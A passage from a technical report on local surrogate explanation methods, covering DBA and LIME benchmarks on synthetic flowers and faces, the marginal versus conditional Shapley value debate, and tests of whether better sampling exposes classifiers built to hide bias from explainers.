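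A check in the 2021 paper found a larger effect. For one engine, the network gave a 56% probability that maintenance was needed, and LioNets pointed to high recent readings from one sensor. Lowering that sensor's last ten readings by 0.1 reduced the probability to 35%. This is good evidence that the network responds to those readings, though only from one example. It doesn't confirm Mollas and colleagues' suggestion that changing the readings would prolong the engine's life, because a sensor reading may only be a symptom of wear.

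### Flowers with a known rule

A test with a planted rule avoids altering one feature at a time. Vlassopoulos and colleagues evaluated DBA on the artificial flowers from their label-stability test, whose classes they had defined themselves. The five parameters behind each flower are petal length (PL), petal width (PW), sepal length (SL), sepal width (SW) and colour (C), and the drawing program chooses each one independently. The sepals are the outer leaves around the petals. A flower belongs to class A if

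$$0.33\,(PL + PW + C) < 0.5 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.33\,(PL + PW + SL) > 0.4$$

and to class B otherwise. Each inequality defines a plane in the space of the five parameters. Sepal width appears in neither, so a correct explanation should ignore it.

The network received only images and labels, but it was accurate enough that its boundary should lie close to the two planes for flowers of this kind. The explanation methods didn't receive the parameters either, only annotations of whether each parameter was above or below the middle of its range.

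The score is the cosine similarity between the surrogate's coefficients β and a plane's true coefficients *t*:

$$\cos(\beta, t) = \frac{\beta \cdot t}{\lVert\beta\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

It is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Unlike the Altruist test, it accounts for the coefficients' relative sizes as well as their signs.

The comparison is again with the version of LIME that shares DBA's VAE and attributes, which Vlassopoulos and colleagues call LIME-ATT. It draws codes with the spread of the training data, weights them by distance from the instance's code, and fits a linear model to the network's probabilities. Each method drew 500 samples per flower. The averages for 50 flowers were:

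| Method | Similarity to the nearest plane | Similarity to the better-matching plane |
|---|---|---|
| DBA | 0.858 | 0.925 |
| LIME-ATT | 0.570 | 0.719 |
| One linear model for all flowers | 0.403 | 0.454 |

A similarity of 0.858 corresponds to an angle of 31° and one of 0.570 to an angle of 55°. The nearest plane isn't always the right target, because some flowers in class B fail both conditions and stay in class B after crossing it. The second column allows for this, but it also scores each method against whichever plane it matches better.

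LIME-ATT's surrogate had an R² of only 21.7% on its own samples, so in this case low fidelity was a warning sign that the coefficients might be wrong. DBA's surrogate correctly predicted the class of 97.0% of its own samples, but that is a classification accuracy and can't be compared with an R².

### Why a shared VAE did not bring equal accuracy

Both methods use the VAE's decoder and measure of distance, but the VAE doesn't determine where they sample. Flower codes have ten dimensions and roughly follow a standard normal distribution. Even if LIME-ATT centres its samples on the instance, they typically lie about 3.2 units from it, and fewer than one in 5,000 falls within one unit. The boundary was only 0.6 units away on average in the direction DBA found. DBA draws its samples around a boundary point, so they can stay near one plane.

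A wide sample includes flowers near both planes. Larger petals move a flower out of class A at the first plane and into it at the second. The table gives each parameter's coefficient for class A after standardisation.

| | Petal length | Petal width | Sepal length | Sepal width | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plane | −0.038 | −0.057 | 0 | 0 | −0.067 |
| Second plane | 0.038 | 0.057 | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
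| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0.038 | 0 | −0.067 |

A surrogate that gave the planes equal weight would assign petal size no influence, although it matters at both planes. Its cosine similarity would be 0.61 with the first plane and 0.24 with the second. Something similar happened for the flower on which DBA had its greatest advantage, where all the other methods missed the importance of petal length.

Vlassopoulos and colleagues also repeated the test without images, a network or a VAE, giving both methods the five parameters and the true classes directly. This removed all error from encoding and decoding, but similarity to the nearest plane rose by less than 0.1 for each method, to 0.906 for DBA and 0.665 for LIME. The two methods still differed by 0.24, so in this experiment the choice of where to sample mattered more than the quality of the neighbours.

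The benchmark suits DBA because the correct answer is the direction of a boundary, which DBA is designed to find. LIME is meant to describe the probabilities around the instance, which can give a different answer. For one patient in a heart-disease dataset, DBA gave the number of major vessels a large positive influence, while LIME gave it a large negative one. Vlassopoulos and colleagues accept that both results could be right.

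The planted rule is also simpler than most rules a network learns from real data. It has two flat planes and five parameters that vary independently, so the test leaves out the correlated features that make coefficients from decoded neighbours ambiguous. A harder version could make petal length and petal width almost perfectly correlated and have only one of them determine the class. The planes also define only how the flowers were labelled, and the network may reproduce those labels using different features. For instance, it could respond to total petal area and still classify nearly every flower correctly.

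### Smiling faces

On the CelebA photographs, the network learned a simpler rule, which was to pick out smiling women, so "smile" and "male" should have the largest coefficients, with opposite signs. Over 30 faces, DBA and LIME-ATT both detected that these two attributes were important. A third method, CEM-MAF, which searches for a similar face in the other class, got the sign of "male" wrong even though it used the same VAE.

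LIME-ATT also reproduced DBA's finding that the network is sensitive to blur and open mouths, although LIME-ATT's R² was only 32.7%. A surrogate can therefore fit the probabilities badly and still pick out the same attributes as a better-fitting one.

The two methods share a decoder and the same learned directions for the attributes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. If the direction for "blurry" also altered the mouth, it would mislead both. The labels define who counts as a smiling woman, but they don't show which shortcuts the network took. Slightly blurring real photographs and passing them to the network would test the finding without the decoder.

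## Realistic neighbours and the question being answered

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should depend on a network's outputs for impossible inputs, such as a blood sample in which only haematocrit has changed. Supporters of realistic neighbours argue that training never constrained those outputs and that the hospital will probably never act on them. Critics reply that a surrogate fitted to realistic neighbours can give weight to a feature the network ignores, as happened on the line x₂ = x₁.

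Both arguments are sound, and much of the disagreement comes from wanting explanations to answer different questions.

### MeLIME's spiral

In the spiral experiment of Botari and colleagues, a network predicts arc length, the distance along the spiral from its centre to a point. Leaving out the small random displacements they added, the spiral is

$$x_1 = \theta\cos\theta, \qquad x_2 = \theta\sin\theta, \qquad y = \tfrac12\left[\theta\sqrt{1+\theta^2} + \sinh^{-1}\theta\right]$$

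where θ is the angle in radians and *y* is the arc length. Near (0, 8), the spiral crosses the vertical axis at θ = 5π/2, or about 7.85. The rates of change there are

$$\frac{dx_1}{d\theta} = -7.85, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{d\theta} = 1, \qquad \frac{dy}{d\theta} = \sqrt{1+\theta^2} = 7.92$$

Dividing the first two by the third gives the change in coordinates per unit of movement along the spiral, (−0.99, 0.13). The shortest coefficient vector that predicts this one-unit rise in arc length is the same. This agrees with MeLIME's explanation, which Botari and colleagues show only as a chart.

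LIME ranked the second coordinate high, which can also be correct. One turn earlier, the spiral crosses the vertical axis at a height of 1.57, where the arc length is about 2.1. At a height of 7.85, the arc length is about 32.5. A network that fits both turns must therefore raise its output by about 30 while x₂ rises by 6.3 and x₁ stays at zero. The average slope is 4.8 per unit of x₂, much steeper than any slope along the spiral. LIME's samples cover the gap between the turns, so its ranking can describe how the network behaves across that region, but it is wrong about how arc length changes when a point moves slightly along the spiral.

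At (0, 7.85), a network could even depend on x₂ alone. On the exact spiral, θ equals the distance from the centre, so a network could compute the arc length from that distance. Its gradient at the point would then be (0, 7.92). If a decoder kept all the neighbours on a short, nearly straight stretch of the spiral, a lightly penalised surrogate would still have coefficients of about (−0.99, 0.13).

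In the experiment, Botari and colleagues used MeLIME's kernel density generator rather than its VAE. This generator picks a random training point within a set radius of the instance and adds Gaussian noise, so the neighbours vary across the spiral as well as along it. If the network had used only the distance from the centre, the linear fit would have revealed this, given enough variation across the spiral. The result therefore suggests that, near the data, the network's output changed mainly along the spiral.

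### The same dispute over Shapley values

A similar debate concerns Shapley values, which come from game theory and give each feature a share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. Suppose a program reveals a patient's measurements one at a time. A measurement's Shapley value is the change in the model's expected output when that measurement is revealed, averaged over every possible order. The popular SHAP software can compute these values by fitting a weighted linear model similar to LIME's.

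The program has to fill in the measurements it hasn't revealed yet. If *S* is the set of revealed features, there are two common definitions of the expected output:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

When only the haemoglobin value of 10 is known, the marginal version draws haematocrit from all patients. The conditional version draws it from patients whose haemoglobin is 10, so haematocrit stays near 30.

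Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version with a small example. Two features are always equal, taking the values (0, 0) half the time and (1, 1) the other half, and the model returns x₁. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 0.5 above average. Conditional Shapley values give each feature 0.25, although the model ignores x₂. Marginal Shapley values give 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

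Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation should treat a program's inputs as the causes of its output. Someone can change one input without changing the others, however strongly the quantities are related in the world. The early SHAP paper defined its values using the conditional expectation and used the marginal one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation the right definition and warn against "improving" it.

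Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, take the opposite side. They generated 10,000 rows of 20 features. In 99% of the rows, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model detected the outliers perfectly, so a good explanation should rank those five features highest. Marginal Shapley values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed much less often. The marginal method combines values from different rows, which created new outliers and obscured what was unusual about the original row. But outlier detectors are designed to respond to broken correlations, so the problem is likely to be milder for many other models.

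Frye and colleagues' second example is an income classifier, which they altered so that the marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero. The altered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people, and the two networks had similar conditional values. The marginal value may be accurate for the sex column itself, since the network could get similar information from other columns, such as whether a person is listed as a husband or a wife. Frye and colleagues conclude that conditional values measure dependence on the information in a feature, not on the column itself.

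Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional values also gave importance to body mass index, which the model had never received, because it correlates with the features the model used. This would be misleading in a description of the model's formula, but it could help an investigator check whether a model relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its designers left out.

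Chen and colleagues then compared the two versions on loans and on genes. In the loan test, they replaced each applicant's features with the average values, starting with the feature that had the highest Shapley value. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted log-odds of default much faster. But this was bound to happen with their logistic regression, whose marginal Shapley values in log-odds are

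$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

This equals the reduction from setting feature *i* to its mean, μᵢ. The test illustrates what marginal values measure but is not independent evidence that they help applicants.

The gene test used real activity measurements for 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Chen and colleagues trained a lasso model, which tends to give weight to one gene in a correlated group and none to the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they shared credit with correlated genes that the lasso had left out. Marginal values worked about as well when the model was an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated genes. Training the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours. A researcher who wants to learn about the data may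 therefore do better to train a different model than to use a different explanation method.

### Attempts at a compromise

Conditional sampling also requires a good model of the data. Frye and colleagues tried a VAE with an additional encoder for incomplete inputs, and measured how well it could be used to predict a model's output from some of the features. On a dataset about drug use, the mean squared error was 0.0634 with marginal sampling and 0.0536 with the VAE. The lowest possible error was 0.0436, so the VAE achieved about half of the possible improvement. A network trained directly to predict the conditional average reached 0.0441. It was more accurate than the VAE on all four datasets and needed roughly a tenth as many queries to the model, but it has to be retrained for every model it explains.

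*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) combines the two approaches. Its method, ManifoldShap, samples as the marginal version does but ignores rows outside a region where data are common. In one test, two features had a correlation of 0.85 and the model used only the first. The second feature still ranked above the first for more than 30% of 500 points with conditional values, 4% with ManifoldShap and none with marginal values.

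Taufiq and colleagues then made the model respond to the second feature, but only outside a region that a VAE estimated to contain 99.9% of the data. Marginal values ranked that feature higher for over half the points, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap. A smaller region better protects the values from strange model behaviour outside it, but also makes them depend more on correlations. ManifoldShap also needs features to vary somewhat independently in the data, so it couldn't separate haemoglobin from haematocrit if the two always changed together.

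The dispute continues in 2026. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of common software such as TreeSHAP default to marginal sampling, but recommends conditional values for finding which features carry information about a prediction. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional Shapley values standard. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for computing them, warns that marginal values can mislead when features are highly dependent.

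People may also prefer less realistic comparisons. In a study described in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a version that samples every absent feature independently, although it produces the most unrealistic rows. That rating doesn't show that the analysts understood what those rows left out.

### How a neighbourhood sets the objective

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that no explanation is best for every neighbourhood. If every linear model misses the network's output by at least *d* at some input, then so does a linear surrogate, however well it fits its own neighbours. The error will appear in any neighbourhood that includes that input. The theorem does not determine which neighbourhood a user should choose.

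Han and colleagues also propose a check on explanation methods. If the network is itself linear, the surrogate should recover it at some setting of the sampling noise. A surrogate fitted to neighbours confined to x₂ = x₁ fails this check at every setting, because it gives coefficients of (1.5, 1.5) for a network that computes 3x₁, where the correct coefficients are (3, 0). The check is appropriate for someone who wants to know the network's formula, but it is less informative about a surrogate meant to describe how predictions vary among real patients.

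Papers often don't state what an explanation is for. In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) compare methods that all claim to explain one prediction but query the network in very different parts of the input space. In their example, a customer who was refused credit may want to know how their application differs from similar successful ones, while a regulator may be looking for discrimination. They argue that researchers should specify such needs before designing a neighbourhood, because the neighbourhood determines what the surrogate's coefficients mean.

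Sarpong and Commey (2026) make a similar case in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an explanation. For the methods in this report, a description of how neighbours were sampled would need to include the decoder and the noise added to the code, since both determine which features can vary.

### Models that behave differently when probed

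Auditors have another reason to use realistic neighbours. A model may treat LIME's unrealistic rows fairly and still discriminate against real people. LIME's explanation would then be accurate for those rows but useless to the auditor.

In *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) tested whether better sampling would expose such models. They replaced LIME's sampling with a VAE, a radial basis function (RBF) network that generates rows from Gaussian clusters, or a collection of random trees. On real data, each model under test used only a sensitive feature to make its decisions: race in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, gender in German credit data, and the percentage of white residents in data on crime in US communities.

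The table gives the share of held-out cases in which the explanation ranked the sensitive feature first. The models were meant to deceive ordinary LIME, and COMPAS and the communities data each had two versions of the model.

| Test | Ordinary LIME | VAE | RBF network | Random trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, version 1 | 0% | 67.6% | 100% | 100% |
| COMPAS, version 2 | 10% | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |
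| German credit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Communities, version 1 | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Communities, version 2 | 0% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also tested models meant to deceive the improved samplers. Across all versions, the random trees exposed the bias in 92% to 100% of cases on COMPAS and German credit. The VAE exposed it in at most 68% of cases on COMPAS and never on German credit. On the communities data, however, the VAE exposed it in up to 40% of cases, while the trees and the RBF network never did. Many features in that dataset are shares of a population that must add up to 100%, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the generators did not reproduce such strict relationships.

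They attribute the VAE's poor results to badly chosen settings. The size of the neighbourhood may also have contributed. The VAE generated rows close to the instance, while the other two generators sampled the whole dataset and used LIME's weights to favour nearby rows. If almost all of the VAE's neighbours had the same gender as the applicant, the surrogate would have had little data for estimating gender's effect.

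Results for another method, IME, weaken the general case for realistic neighbours. IME estimates Shapley values by mixing values from the instance with values from real rows, which can produce impossible combinations. On COMPAS and German credit, it still exposed the bias in 67% to 99% of cases. With the VAE as its sampler, the figure fell to between 25% and 51%.

These scores measure only how often each method detects a bias that is present. A method that always ranked race first would score 100%. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja point out that even a few correct explanations could alert an inspector, but the usefulness of such an alert depends on how often the method raises false alarms about fair models. Realistic neighbours can cause false alarms by shifting influence from a legitimate feature to a sensitive one that correlates with it. Running the same test on models that ignore the sensitive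 feature would measure the false alarm rate.

### Choosing neighbours for a purpose

For debugging, a developer often needs to know which inputs the network uses. Changing one feature at a time answers this directly, even if the resulting row is unrealistic. Unrealistic rows can also occur in practice. A clerk may enter a haemoglobin of 1.0 instead of 10, or one engine sensor may fail while the others still work. Realistic neighbours would not show how the network responds to such errors. They are better suited to finding faults that affect ordinary inputs, which a developer can then confirm by changing one feature at a time. This is easier with text because a sentence often remains natural when one word changes, and LIME-LLM makes use of this.

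To test whether a bank's network uses an applicant's sex directly, an auditor can change only that entry for many real applicants and see whether the decisions change, provided the network treats the altered rows normally. Realistic neighbours or conditional Shapley values are better for testing whether decisions depend on sex by any route, though they can't identify which column carries the information. If the two kinds of test disagree widely, the auditor has reason to investigate further. The auditor should also compare the network's decisions on unaltered records, because the network can't distinguish these from ordinary applications.

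Advice to the person affected depends on what that person can change. In the earlier example, the network used only haemoglobin, and the surrogate's coefficients were −0.016 for haemoglobin and −0.048 for haematocrit. If a treatment raises haemoglobin by one gram and haematocrit by three percentage points, the surrogate predicts a change of −0.016 − 3 × 0.048 = −0.16, which is exactly right. A doctor who used only the haematocrit coefficient would get the wrong answer.

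However, correlated features don't always change together when someone acts. A loan applicant who pays off a credit card reduces their debt without changing their income, even if debt and income are correlated among applicants. An autoencoder learns the correlation but not which changes would follow from the payment. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) addresses this by using knowledge of how features affect one another, and separates a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other features. For the applicant, it may be enough to work out what their finances would look like after the payment and run the network on the updated application.
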